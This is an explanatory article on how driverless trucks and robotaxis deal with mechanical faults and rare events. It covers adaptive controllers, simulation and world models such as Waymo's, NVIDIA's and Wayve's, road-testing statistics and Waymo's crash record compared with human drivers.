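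They help less with problems that haven't yet affected the truck's motion. FreightWaves points out that an experienced driver may hear a tyre losing air, feel a slight pull in the brakes or smell an electrical part overheating before any sensor reports a fault. The article offers no measurements, and sensors will sometimes detect a problem first, but the point holds for any symptom that no sensor measures. A driverless truck may then detect the fault only when the part fails completely, which leaves it less time and fewer places to stop.

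Developers can also search for failures they haven't listed. Autonomous Vehicle International describes BreakPoint, a Kodiak tool that feeds realistic, changing errors into the driving software and looks for those that expose a failure. The search can find dangerous patterns that no engineer would have listed, but only among the kinds of error the tool can produce. It will miss failures that depend on physical effects the tool doesn't model.

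A system that monitors 1,000 items has 499,500 possible pairs of simultaneous faults, far too many for engineers to write a response to each. Aurora's system instead chooses a response based on the state of the whole truck. This works well when one response is safe for both faults. For example, a truck that loses a side camera and its transmission can still coast to the shoulder using its other sensors. Cases are harder when one fault removes the standard response to the other, as when a burst tyre damages a brake line and reduces braking just when the truck needs to stop.

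Backups make such combinations rare only if the two parts fail independently. Suppose a steering system and its backup each fail once in 10,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 1 in 100 million. If 1% of failures have a cause that disables both systems, such as a shared software error, the chance rises to about 1 in a million.

A single cause can also make a whole fleet fail. Tech Brew's *The day the robotaxis froze* (2026) reports that more than 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped on Wuhan's expressways at about the same time, some of them in the fast lane. The authorities blamed a "system malfunction". Tech Brew sees the event as a weakness of centralised cloud systems, which a second steering motor in each car does not protect against.

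A backup may also have failed without anyone noticing. If mechanics test the backup steering every 1,000 hours, a failure goes undiscovered for 500 hours on average. In the same example, the backup is out of action about 5% of the time, and the chance of losing both systems in a given hour is about 5 in a million, or 500 times the figure for independent failures. Frequent testing lowers this risk, but FreightWaves notes that it requires specialised technicians and workshops, which most routes these trucks may eventually serve do not have.

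Some of the relevant parts in a self-driving truck come from its manufacturer, not the company that automates it. Three weeks after Aurora launched its driverless service in 2025, it put observers back in the driver's seat. Dallas Innovates' *Aurora Puts 'Observers' Back Behind Wheel of Its Self-Driving Trucks* reports that PACCAR, which makes the trucks, had asked for this because the base vehicle contained prototype parts. The request shows that the manufacturer and the developer could disagree about whether the same truck was ready to run with no one on board, though not that any part had failed.

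### Controllers that adapt to damage

A controller can also deal with unlisted failures by working out how the damaged machine now behaves. *Robots That Can Adapt Like Animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2015) is the best-known demonstration and used a six-legged walking robot. The team first ran a long search in simulation with an undamaged robot, which produced a map of about 13,000 ways of walking that used the legs in different proportions, with a predicted speed for each.

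The researchers then damaged the real robot in five ways, including removing a leg. The robot had no diagnosis of the damage and no prepared response. It tried the gait with the highest predicted speed, measured how fast it actually moved, and revised its predictions for similar gaits. If a gait that relied on the missing leg did badly, the robot lowered its predictions for other gaits that relied on that leg. It stopped searching when a gait it had tried reached at least 90% of the highest speed still predicted for any other gait. It found a workable gait in less than two minutes.

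This is much closer to real generalisation than a list of faults and responses, because the simulation contained no damage. It succeeded because the map contained many different ways to do the same job and a bad attempt wasted only a few seconds, neither of which is true for a truck on a highway.

NASA has tested adaptive control on an aircraft in flight, where there is even less room for failed attempts. *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project with Adaptation to a Simulated Stabilator Failure* (2007), by Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, describes a modified F-15 fighter with a neural network in its flight controls. The network adjusted itself during flight to reduce the gap between the aircraft's intended and actual responses. The engineers simulated a jammed stabilator, a movable surface at the tail, and pilots flew in formation with the adaptation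 on and off.

Adaptation generally improved the aircraft's response in pitch, the up-and-down movement of its nose. But it also brought a tendency towards oscillations in roll, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's movements reinforce each other. A controller that changes itself can therefore introduce a new problem while correcting the original one. Truck developers have good reason to prefer a fixed response that they can test beforehand, at least for failures they can foresee.

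More recent controllers adapt faster because they learn how to adapt during their training. *LocoFormer* (Liu, Pathak and Agarwal, 2025) trained a single controller in simulation on a huge variety of computer-generated robots with randomly varied physical properties. The controller can infer what kind of body it is controlling from a long record of its recent movements and their results. It then controlled real robots that it had not trained on, and coped with added weight and failed motors. In extreme cases it fell at first but did better in later attempts.

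Such a record is also the remedy that theory suggests for a dead transmission. It is less clear whether a failed motor was outside the training distribution, because the training covered so many bodies that a damaged robot may have resembled some of them. This hardly matters to a truck developer, because training on thousands of simulated faults would be worthwhile even if it made real faults less novel.

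No controller can make a dead gearbox turn the wheels, so even perfect adaptation has a limit when a truck's transmission fails. The six-legged robot, by contrast, could still walk after losing a leg because its other legs could compensate. The truck's controller may learn to brake more gently to save momentum, but the main change has to be in the goal, from continuing the trip to reaching a safe place. A fault management system makes that change with a simple rule. Adaptive control is more useful in partial failures, such as a burst tyre or a brake that pulls to one side, where the truck can still carry out the intended manoeuvre if the software changes its commands.

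### The record in service

There appears to be no public account of a transmission failure in a driverless vehicle as of December 2026. Such failures may have gone unreported, since a truck parked on the shoulder with a broken gearbox is unlikely to make the news.

In the nearest documented case, cars lost drive for a different reason. After the Fourth of July fireworks in San Francisco in 2026, Waymo's electric robotaxis sat in gridlock for hours. The Next Web (2026) reports that some ran out of charge and had to wait for tow crews. BGR's *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* describes cars that stopped in the middle of the road. But a battery runs down gradually and predictably, and these cars were barely moving. The incident raises doubts about how the fleet planned for low charge, but it doesn't show how a vehicle would handle a sudden loss of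 drive at highway speed.

Older official records are too coarse to show how often mechanical parts failed. Consumer Watchdog notes that Google listed 272 of the 341 takeovers in its first report to California under "a failure of the autonomous technology", a category that combined broken wires with odd sensor readings and irregularities in steering and braking.

California's new rules are more specific. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) requires companies to report system failures, which its *Order to Adopt* defines to include a malfunction in any "other vehicle system" that prevents the automated system from driving reliably. A failed transmission clearly qualifies. The DMV's *Dynamic Driving Task Performance Relevant System Failure Reporting Template* has one code for all hardware problems, but companies must also describe the type of problem in plain language, so anyone looking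 for transmission failures will have to read the descriptions.

The main weakness of the reporting requirement is that it excludes the most informative case, in which a truck with no one aboard loses drive and coasts to the shoulder by itself. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* limits the requirement to cases where a test driver takes over in response to the failure. The excluded case may be reported elsewhere, because CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking* says that companies must also provide data on immobilised vehicles.

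Some evidence from trucks should become available. OECD's *California Permits Public Road Testing of Self-Driving Trucks Amid Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Aurora and Kodiak have received permits to test heavy trucks in California with safety drivers. If a transmission fails on one of these trucks and the driver takes over, the reporting rule will apply. The report would show that the failure happened, but not what the truck would have done if the driver had not taken over.

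International rules may also come to cover such failures more clearly. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts negotiations on vehicle regulations, is preparing guidance on what manufacturers of automated driving systems should report. An earlier draft referred to a failure in an "actuator", a device that carries out a command, such as a steering motor, and it was debatable whether this included a gearbox. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) summarises a proposal of August 13, 2026 to refer instead to any hardware failure that compromises the system's ability to do the whole driving task, which would include a failed gearbox.

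Under a related proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs, the faults an automated system must handle include those that produce no warning signal but that a human driver would perceive. If regulators adopt and enforce it, developers will have to find substitutes for at least some of what a driver hears, feels and smells.

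## Testing rare events in simulation

A company can burst a truck's tyre on a test track, but it can't arrange a tornado or crash a truck thousands of times. Developers test such events by running the driving software in a simulation. How much these tests show depends on where the scenarios came from and how closely the simulation matches reality.

### How a rare event becomes a test

In simulation, developers can replay an event that a vehicle recorded, change its details, or invent a new one. Waymo's *How do we prepare for rare and odd situations on the road?* (2015), written when Waymo was still a Google project, describes a team that invented odd situations. On a test track, team members came out of a roadside portable toilet, slowly or in a leap, as the car approached. Engineers could then vary the scene in simulation, for example by making the pedestrian taller or having them run into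 traffic at a different angle. Waymo's *Where next 10 million miles will take us* (2018) reports that by October 2018 the company was simulating 10 million miles a day and using such variation, which it called "fuzzing", to make recorded encounters harder.

Engineers can turn one simulated scene, such as a pedestrian stepping out of a roadside toilet, into many tests with little extra work by varying its properties. Trying every combination of ten values for each of five properties gives 100,000 tests. But all of these tests involve the same event, and they cover only the properties that someone chose to vary.

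Aurora sorts the situations its trucks may meet into three classes by frequency. Class A contains common events, which engineers often turn directly into simulations. Class B contains events that the trucks have rarely met, so engineers simulate them and then create variations. Class C contains plausible events that the trucks have never met, so engineers have to build the simulations from scratch.

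For class C, Aurora starts from the US road-safety regulator's catalogue of the types of crash that police have reported among human drivers. Engineers vary the vehicles' movements, the positions of other road users and the road layout, and deliberately make the scenarios difficult. The catalogue includes crashes that the engineers might not have thought of. But because it is based on human drivers, it is unlikely to include mistakes peculiar to automated systems, such as following a road printed on a wall, as one model did in Fail2Drive.

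Aurora also recreated real crashes. *Preventing fatal collisions* (Beuse, 2023) describes a review of fatal crashes between 2018 and 2022 that involved human-driven heavy trucks on Aurora's launch route between Dallas and Houston. In 29 cases, Aurora's system could have been driving the vehicle that initiated the crash. The company concluded from its simulations that the system would have prevented all 29. Engineers then varied details such as speeds and positions. Beuse reports consistently strong results but gives no figures.

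This is a good result, but the sample is small. A system that failed in 10% of such crashes would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 29 cases if they were independent (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047). The sample consists of crashes that human drivers initiated, so it leaves out crashes that only the software would cause. Some of the human drivers were presumably tired or distracted, which a computer can't be. Aurora had to rebuild the scenes from the available crash data, so some details were probably estimates.

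Beuse also cites two events on public roads as evidence. In one, a truck began to merge too early and Aurora's truck moved over within its lane to make room. In the other, Aurora's truck waited at an intersection because it predicted that another vehicle would run a red light. Both suggest that skills practised in simulation can carry over to real roads, though neither situation was especially unusual.

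### Why the other traffic has to react

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of simulation using the example of a car that suddenly cuts across three lanes of a freeway. Suppose a Waymo car recorded such an event, and engineers want to know how new software would handle it. In open-loop simulation, they replay the recording, and the other vehicles move exactly as they did originally.

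Replaying recorded traffic can produce false crashes. If the new software brakes harder and travels 5 metres per second slower than the recorded car for four seconds, it ends up 20 metres behind the recorded position. A car that was following 15 metres behind will drive through it, although a real driver would probably have slowed down. Replay can also hide real dangers. If the new software swerves, cars in the next lane don't brake or swerve in response, so the simulation leaves out a chain of reactions that might end in a crash.

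In closed-loop simulation, the other vehicles react to the one being tested. Waabi says its simulator, Waabi World, first generates what the truck's sensors would detect. The driving software then chooses a manoeuvre, the simulator updates the truck's position, and the other road users choose their own manoeuvres. This cycle repeats until the scenario ends, so a small early mistake can lead to a larger one, as it can on a real road.

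Replay is still good enough for some tests. Aurora replays footage of road debris to check whether a new version of its perception software detects it, which works because the debris doesn't need to react. Other tests compare the software's plan with what an expert driver did, such as when the driver began a right turn. In 2025, Aurora was still developing realistic sensor simulation, and most of its perception tests used real-world data. Its tests of invented events may therefore show more about how the software plans around a hazard than about whether it would detect the hazard.

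Closed-loop simulation also requires a model of how other drivers behave. When a car cuts across three lanes, the drivers behind it may brake, swerve or do nothing, and developers have few recordings showing how often each happens. The simulated drivers are therefore least likely to behave realistically in the rare events that developers most want to test.

### Generating scenes that no Waymo car has recorded

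One way to build a realistic simulation is to reconstruct a three-dimensional scene from recordings, so that the simulated car can take a slightly different path from the original. The images become unrealistic when the car strays too far from that path, because no sensor recorded what it would see there. A world model, which learns to generate scenes that change over time, can fill in the missing parts or create a whole new scene.

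In February 2026, Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, a simulator based on Google DeepMind's Genie 3. Genie 3 learned to generate environments that users can move through by training on a very large and varied collection of videos. Waymo reasons that a simulator trained only on its own fleet's recordings would be limited to what the fleet has encountered, whereas Genie 3's videos contain much broader knowledge of the world.

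Waymo then trained the model further to produce lidar measurements as well as camera images. The two have to match. If an elephant appears in the image, the lidar data must show an elephant-shaped object at the same place and distance, or the driving software will receive contradictory information.

Engineers can control the simulation in three ways. They can specify the car's driving actions, for example to test whether it could safely have gone ahead when it yielded. They can change the scene's layout, including the roads, the traffic signals, and the positions and behaviour of other road users. They can also use text to change the weather or time of day, or to request an entirely invented scene. Waymo's examples include a tornado, a lion, a pedestrian dressed as a T. rex, and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture.

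The model can also convert ordinary dashcam footage into the camera and lidar data that a Waymo car would have received in the same place. Waymo considers this its most realistic method because it starts from real footage. Long scenes, such as two vehicles negotiating a narrow lane, need more computing power and their quality is harder to maintain, so Waymo uses a more efficient version of the model for them.

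The examples show that the model can generate a very wide range of scenes, but they are much weaker evidence that the scenes are accurate or that the driving software handles them well. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* notes that the announcement included no benchmark results or independent evaluation. The simulated lidar data are especially hard to check for something like an elephant, because Waymo presumably has few or no real lidar recordings of one.

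The flood is also difficult to simulate. Still water can reflect laser pulses away from the sensor, so a real lidar might record a gap where the simulated one records a surface. A convincing picture of a flooded street also may not show what matters most for safety, such as how deep the water is and the depth at which the car would start to float.

### Waymo's automated critic

Waymo simulates far more driving than people could review, so it uses another AI system, the Waymo Critic, to evaluate the results. The Critic looks for traffic violations, unsafe behaviour and less serious problems such as uncomfortable braking. It also evaluates driving on public roads, so engineers can concentrate on the hardest cases.

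Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes two ways the company uses the Critic to improve its driving software. In the first, Waymo trains the software in simulation, with rewards or penalties for its actions. In the second, the Critic searches records of real driving for poor decisions, and Waymo generates better alternatives to use as training data. The company then tests the changes in simulation, where the Critic checks that they fixed the problem. Waymo releases the new software only after a safety review finds no unreasonable risk.

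Waymo says that driving software without a good critic risks "grading its own homework", but it develops its driving software, simulator and Critic from the same underlying model. It adapts this model into a large version for each task, then trains smaller, faster models to imitate the large ones. Both improvements and mistakes in the underlying model can therefore carry over to all three systems. If the underlying model treats deep water like a wet road, the simulator may generate a flood that is safe to drive through, the software may learn to drive through it, and the Critic may rate that as good driving.

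Zhang, Wald and their co-authors at Stanford describe a similar problem in *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* (2026). If a simulator understates the risk of skidding in rain, a vehicle trained in it may learn to drive too fast. The vehicle will then score well in tests that use the same simulator.

Waymo partly addresses this problem by using explicit descriptions of objects and roads to check the driving. Its underlying model produces these alongside learned internal representations. Software can work out from positions and shapes whether two vehicles collided, without relying on the Critic's judgement. This helps when the simulated scene is accurate, but it can't detect that the simulated road has too much grip.

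### NVIDIA and Wayve

In 2026, NVIDIA introduced OmniDreams, a video model for simulating driving that was further trained on 21,000 hours of driving. It works with a program called AlpaSim, which tracks the car's position and the state of the scene. OmniDreams uses this information, a text prompt and the most recent images to generate the next few camera frames. The driving model responds to those frames, AlpaSim updates the car's position, and the cycle repeats. Generating only a few frames at a time lets the scene change as soon as the car does something unexpected.

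NVIDIA also ran standard detection software on the generated images to test whether they preserve the information a driving model needs. For lane markings, the detector scored 0.828 on a scale from 0 to 1 that accounts for both missed and false detections. It is hard to tell how much of the shortfall comes from the images without the same detector's score on the matching real footage.

Wayve, a British developer of driving software, has built a series of world models called GAIA. The second, described in *GAIA-2* (2025), lets engineers specify the car's speed and the curve of its path, the weather, the road layout, and the position and size of each moving road user. EVMagz reports that GAIA-3 is about twice as large as GAIA-2 and was trained on about ten times as much data.

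Autonomous Vehicle International reports Wayve as saying that, in early studies, tests in GAIA-3 closely matched results from real driving, and that the model cut the rejection rate for synthetic tests fivefold. Comparing simulated tests with real driving is the right kind of check, but without figures for how close the match was, and for which kinds of event, the claim is little evidence about rare situations.

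### Whether generated scenes improve driving

*OpenLongTail* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the clearest evidence that generated images can help train a driving model. Many rare events are recorded only in dashcam videos, which show the view ahead, but driving models often need views from several cameras. OpenLongTail estimates the car's path from the front video and generates the missing side and rear views, so the rare events can be real even though much of the surrounding scene is generated.

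Liu and colleagues used such data to train Alpamayo R1, an NVIDIA vision-language-action model, and tested it in closed-loop simulation on 53 rare events, including work zones, unusual vehicles and complex intersections.

| Further training | Average score | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.534 | 58.8% |
| 10,000 randomly chosen driving examples | 0.716 | 11.1% |
| NVIDIA's rare events, with generated side views | 0.748 | 0% |
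| NVIDIA's rare events, with real side views | 0.764 | 0% |
| NVIDIA's and Waymo's rare events, with generated side views | 0.748 | 5.6% |

The generated side views were almost as useful as real ones, which is encouraging because dashcam videos are much easier to collect than recordings from several synchronised cameras. But most of the improvement over the original model didn't require rare events. Training on randomly chosen examples raised the score to 0.716, only 0.032 below the result with generated views.

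The collision rates are probably based on only about 18 of the 53 events, because they match fractions with 17 or 18 in the denominator, such as 2/18 for 11.1%. If so, the difference between 11.1% and zero is just two events.

Adding rare events from Waymo's public dataset helped in some situations and hurt in others. The score for uncommon vehicles rose from 0.717 to 0.765, but the score for complex intersections fell from 0.747 to 0.699. Liu and colleagues attribute the fall to a mismatch in the data. NVIDIA's collection, for instance, contained 62 examples of people directing traffic, while Waymo's contained none. The benefit therefore depended on how closely the added events resembled those in the test, as one would expect if the model was mainly learning to handle particular situations. The test was run in simulation, so it doesn't show how much the extra training would help on real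 roads.

### What the simulator may get wrong

A model that can generate an elephant still won't test the driving software on one until a person or another program requests it. Crash reports, dashcam footage and automated searches like Kodiak's BreakPoint can reduce the need for people to think of scenarios. Waymo also argues that closed-loop simulation lets it discover rare events before its cars encounter them. But these methods can find only what somebody has recorded or what the simulator can produce. A simulator that runs one car at a time, for example, can't show what happens when a power cut makes hundreds of cars request remote help at once.

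The simulator also has to generalise. *ReSim* (Yang, Chitta and colleagues, 2025) found that world models trained only on recordings of careful driving misrepresent dangerous driving. An earlier model, Vista, failed to follow a command to simulate a car steering off the road. A simulator with this flaw could make a bad driving model look safe by generating safe outcomes for unsafe actions.

Yang and colleagues reduced the problem by adding 88,000 short clips from the CARLA simulator, including some in which the car chose its steering and speed at random. They then measured how far the path in the generated video differed from the requested path, using Waymo recordings that the model had not trained on. For ordinary driving, the error was 1.89 for Vista, 1.18 for their own model without the CARLA clips, and 0.86 with them. For dangerous actions, they relied on human judges, who preferred their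 model's videos for realism and for following the requested path. But people can judge whether a crash looks plausible more easily than whether it is physically correct, and the added clips are only as accurate as CARLA's physics.

A video model learns mostly from vehicles that work, so it has little basis for predicting how a truck moves after a mechanical failure. Developers can avoid this problem by calculating the vehicle's motion separately. In a system divided like NVIDIA's, engineers could represent a dead transmission by setting the force from the engine to zero, and the video model would only have to show the view from a slowing truck.

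A dead transmission may therefore be easier to simulate than a flood. A burst tyre or a seized gearbox is harder, because the result depends on how the tyres grip and how the trailer pushes the tractor. To simulate these well, engineers need measurements from physical tests such as Kodiak's. Waymo's published examples include a broken-down truck blocking the road, but in that case the Waymo car itself still responds normally to its controls.

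Running more simulations doesn't correct an error in the simulator. Suppose a car would really crash in 5% of a certain kind of event, but the simulator misses two out of every five of those crashes. It will report a crash rate of about 3%. A billion more runs would make that estimate more precise without bringing it closer to 5%. The number of simulated miles is therefore weak evidence of safety unless developers also compare the simulator's results with real ones.

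### Checking the simulator

NVIDIA checked OmniDreams against NuRec, a simulator that reconstructs scenes from recordings. The company tested four driving models in 501 scenes and changed only the program that generated the images. The models ranked in the same order in both simulators. NVIDIA concludes that a developer could rely on OmniDreams to compare driving models, and argues that NuRec is a good substitute for reality when the car stays near the recorded path.

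This is useful evidence, but the test was fairly easy. Three of the four entrants were the same driving model with four, two or one cameras, so their ranking was not very surprising. Both simulators also used the same traffic and physics, so the comparison could not reveal errors in those. The main advantage of OmniDreams is that it can generate scenes far from the recorded path, where NuRec is least reliable as a check. A correct ranking also doesn't establish that the crash rates are correct, and the rates matter more when a company decides whether a vehicle is safe enough to release.

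Zhang and colleagues conclude that no existing benchmark is adequate for judging a world model in safety-critical use. They also point out that the most useful simulator for a vehicle is often the manufacturer's own, because it depends on private details of the vehicle's sensors and known weaknesses. A public agency may therefore be unable to tell a robust vehicle from one that performs well only in conditions the manufacturer selected.

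Some independent checks are being developed. Zenzic, a British organisation that supports self-driving technology, describes a project by Wayve and the University of Warwick to measure how faithful simulators are across different driving conditions and behaviours. In November 2026, the University of Warwick announced the first international standard for trusted simulation of automated vehicles.

The companies don't claim that simulation is enough. Aurora uses track tests to ground its simulated scenarios in real data, and observes on public roads how other drivers respond to its trucks. Waymo says no amount of simulation can replace driving without a person on board, and concedes that simulations may smooth over new situations. Checking simulations against real driving is a reasonable answer for events common enough to meet on the road, but a weaker one for tornadoes and other events so rare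 that even a large fleet may never encounter a real case for comparison.

### When a simulated event becomes training data

Once developers train a self-driving car on simulated floods, floods are no longer absent from its training data. If the simulation is good, passengers should want this. But if the car later handles a real flood well, that shows its training worked. It is much weaker evidence that the car can handle situations its developers never simulated.

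Tests in simulation have the same problem. Aurora uses variations of the regulator's crash types both to train its system and to validate it. Even if the company keeps the exact test scenes out of training, the system has practised the same kinds of collision. The 29 fatal crashes have a similar weakness as tests, because the regulator's catalogue is meant to cover every kind of crash that police report. Strong results on them may show that the system learned to avoid known kinds of crash, which is valuable, but they can't show how it would respond to a new kind.

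To test generalisation, a developer would have to hold back a whole type of event from training, as Fail2Drive does. But a company that held back floods, for example, would have good reason to add them to its training data as soon as the test was over, to make its cars safer. It would then need another type of event for the next test.

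## What testing and service on public roads can show

On public roads, driving software encounters events that no developer chose or imagined, which a simulator can't provide. A company that drives enough miles will see some of these events and can record how its software responded. But most miles are uneventful, so learning even a little about any one rare situation takes a lot of driving.

### How road testing finds rare cases

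Aurora begins work on a new area by simulating the situations it expects there. Trained operators then drive the roads manually to collect data, and engineers study the recordings to work out which abilities the software needs. Next, the software drives while an operator sits behind the wheel, ready to take over. Aurora writes a separate safety case for this stage, based partly on how it trains its operators and how easily they can regain control. Before removing the operators, Aurora has to complete a new safety case that doesn't rely on those arguments.

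In the supervised stage, developers learn most from the moments when an operator takes over. A good operator acts before the outcome is clear, so the takeover alone doesn't show whether the vehicle would have crashed. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, describes how developers later examine these moments to judge what the vehicle would have done by itself. The number of takeovers is a poor measure of safety because it also falls when operators trust the software more or the company chooses easier routes.

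Companies also expand in stages. Waymo opened its driverless service in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023. By early 2026 it was open to the public in 10 US cities, according to *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Boyd and colleagues, 2026). A small first fleet limits the harm if the software has a weakness that only local roads reveal. Local customs can reveal such a weakness. Koopman mentions the chairs that people put out to reserve parking spaces, and the "Pittsburgh left", in which a driver turns left ahead of oncoming traffic as the light changes.

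A company can quickly use what one vehicle encounters to update the rest of its fleet. When an Aurora truck finds a closed lane, the company can update its map and share the change with every truck. Waymo's automated Critic draws new cases for testing and training from millions of road miles each week. Koopman warns that retraining doesn't always work, and cites a school district's failed attempt to help Waymo train its cars to stop for school buses.

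A large fleet encounters rare events much faster than any person could. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives Waymo's driverless total as 170.7 million miles at the end of 2025. Waymo reports 271.3 million by the end of June 2026, an increase of nearly 4 million miles a week. At this pace, the fleet encounters an event that occurs once in a million miles about four times a week. Someone who drives 700,000 miles in a lifetime has an even chance of never encountering it.

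### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a fleet drives N miles without a death. If the true rate is λ deaths per mile and the deaths are independent, the chance of such a clean record is e^(−λN). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a record this clean would occur only 5% of the time:

e^(−λN) = 0.05, so λ ≈ 3/N

On US roads, roughly one person dies for every 100 million miles driven. By what statisticians call the rule of three, a self-driving fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher.

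Kalra and Paddock brought this arithmetic into the debate about self-driving cars. Using the death rate at the time, 1.09 per 100 million miles, they calculated that 275 million miles would be needed. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years. Estimating such a death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. They concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release.

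Fleets have since grown far beyond 100 cars. At its pace in the first half of 2026, Waymo would cover 275 million miles in about 16 months, though 8.8 billion would take 44 years. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a motorcyclist who ran into the back of a Waymo in September 2025, fell into the path of another car and died. Counting one death, regardless of fault, raises the upper bound on the death rate from 3/N to about 4.7/N, where N is the number of miles driven. For 271 million miles, the bound is 1.75 deaths per 100 million miles, which is above the national average. Waymo says it has not driven enough to show a statistically significant difference in fatal crashes.

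By the same rule, even a very large number of miles may provide little evidence about one rare situation. If something happens once in 10 million miles, Waymo's cars have encountered it about 27 times. Even if they handled it correctly every time, the upper bound on their failure rate would be 3/27, or 11%. If a situation occurs once in 300 million miles, the fleet may never have encountered it.

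The calculation also assumes that the system stays the same, but companies keep changing their software. Waymo combines the miles from all its versions because splitting them by version would leave too few for a reliable comparison. This is reasonable for measuring the service's overall effect, and newer versions are probably better on average. But versions with equal average scores can still differ in rare situations, so an earlier version's success in such a situation is weaker evidence about the version now on the road.

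### Estimating what nobody has seen yet

A company that keeps a log of surprises can estimate how often it will meet new kinds. The method is called the Good–Turing estimate, after the statistician I. J. Good, who published it in 1953, and Alan Turing, whom Good credited with the idea. It requires only the total number of surprises and the number of kinds that appear exactly once:

chance that the next surprise is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen once / total surprises

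Suppose engineers have logged 1,000 surprises, and 300 of them are of a kind that appears only once in the log. The chance that the next surprise will be of a new kind is then about 300/1,000, or 30%.

This works because 300 of the 1,000 surprises in the log are the only ones of their kind. A surprise picked at random from the log therefore has a 30% chance of being new to someone who has seen only the other 999, and the next surprise on the road has about the same chance of being new.

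Companies don't appear to publish logs that would let an outsider work out how often their cars meet new kinds of surprises, so the numbers in this example are invented. If a fleet drives 4 million miles a week and meets a surprise every 100,000 miles, it will log 40 surprises a week. If 30% of those are of a new kind, the fleet will meet about 12 new kinds of surprises a week.

The estimate depends on how engineers sort the log. If they file a sofa and a mattress in the road under "large object", they will have fewer one-off cases than if they list them separately. The best grouping puts two events together only if software that handles one will also handle the other, which engineers may not know until they test the software. The log will also omit any unusual event that neither the software nor a person recognised as such.

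The Good–Turing estimate also assumes that the next surprise comes from the same mix of conditions as the earlier ones. A log from Phoenix would give too low a figure for a city with snow. The estimate also covers only how often new kinds of surprise will appear, not how dangerous they are. A 1% chance of a new kind could be more serious than a 30% chance if the 1% includes flooded roads and the 30% is mostly oddly shaped litter.

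### Why fixing known cases helps less and less

Koopman argues that the long, or heavy, tail of rare events on roads makes them different from a hypothetical case with 1,000 equally common kinds of dangerous surprise. In that case, each fix would remove 0.1% of the original risk, and fixing all 1,000 would eliminate it.

A simple model shows how this affects progress. Suppose there are a million kinds of surprise, all equally harmful when they occur. The second most common kind is half as common as the first, the third is a third as common, and so on. Engineers fix the most common kinds first, and every fix works.

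| Kinds fixed | Share of the original risk removed | Average gain from each fix since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 2 percentage points |
| 100 | 36% | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 52% | 0.018 |
| 10,000 | 68% | 0.0018 |
| 100,000 | 84% | 0.00018 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of fixes removes another 16% of the original risk, so the first ten fixes remove more of it than the 90,000 between the last two rows.

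Rarer kinds of surprise also take longer to find. In this model, the 10,000th most common kind accounts for about one surprise in 144,000. If a car meets a surprise every 100,000 miles, a fleet will meet that kind about once every 14.4 billion miles. At Waymo's pace in early 2026, driving that far would take about 72 years.

Real roads won't follow this formula exactly, and nobody knows how heavy their tail is. Koopman also accepts that a company need not catch every case, only enough that people will tolerate the remaining risk. Judging by news reports about robotaxis, he thinks this is "easily a decade away", if it is possible at all. That timing is his personal judgement and doesn't follow from the shape of the tail.

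The argument is strongest against a system that learns one case at a time. If a fix for sofas also works for mattresses, ladders and fallen signs, the system covers the tail much faster. A general rule of slowing down when something seems wrong could reduce the harm from thousands of kinds of situation that nobody has listed. How fast the system improves therefore depends on how well each fix generalises, which mileage alone doesn't show.

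### The crash record of driverless fleets

Waymo publishes the largest set of driverless crash data that includes mileage. The following Waymo figures cover its 271.3 million miles to June 2026 and count crashes regardless of fault.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
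| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in the Waymo | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |

Waymo had about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 that human drivers would have had over the same distance.

Waymo builds the human benchmark from police crash reports and official estimates of the miles people drive in the same counties. It leaves out freeways and keeps only passenger vehicles. It then gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since crashes are more common on dense streets.

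Waymo also raises the human benchmark to allow for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without this correction, the benchmark would be about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower, instead of 82%.

Another possible error comes from counting crashes instead of the vehicles involved in them. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver had a crash after 100 miles. Waymo's figures count each of its vehicles involved in a crash, so the human benchmark has to count vehicles too. Otherwise, a fleet that drove exactly like people would seem to crash about twice as often as they do.

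Most of these methods come from peer-reviewed papers by Waymo's own researchers. The latest, by Kusano and colleagues in 2025, covered 56.7 million miles. Waymo reports that it found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, independently compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers. Its preprint, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), covers about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers read the crash reports that companies must send to the federal regulator and excluded very minor contacts by counting only crashes they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's rate for these crashes was 68% lower than that of human drivers, and its rate for injury crashes was 81% lower.

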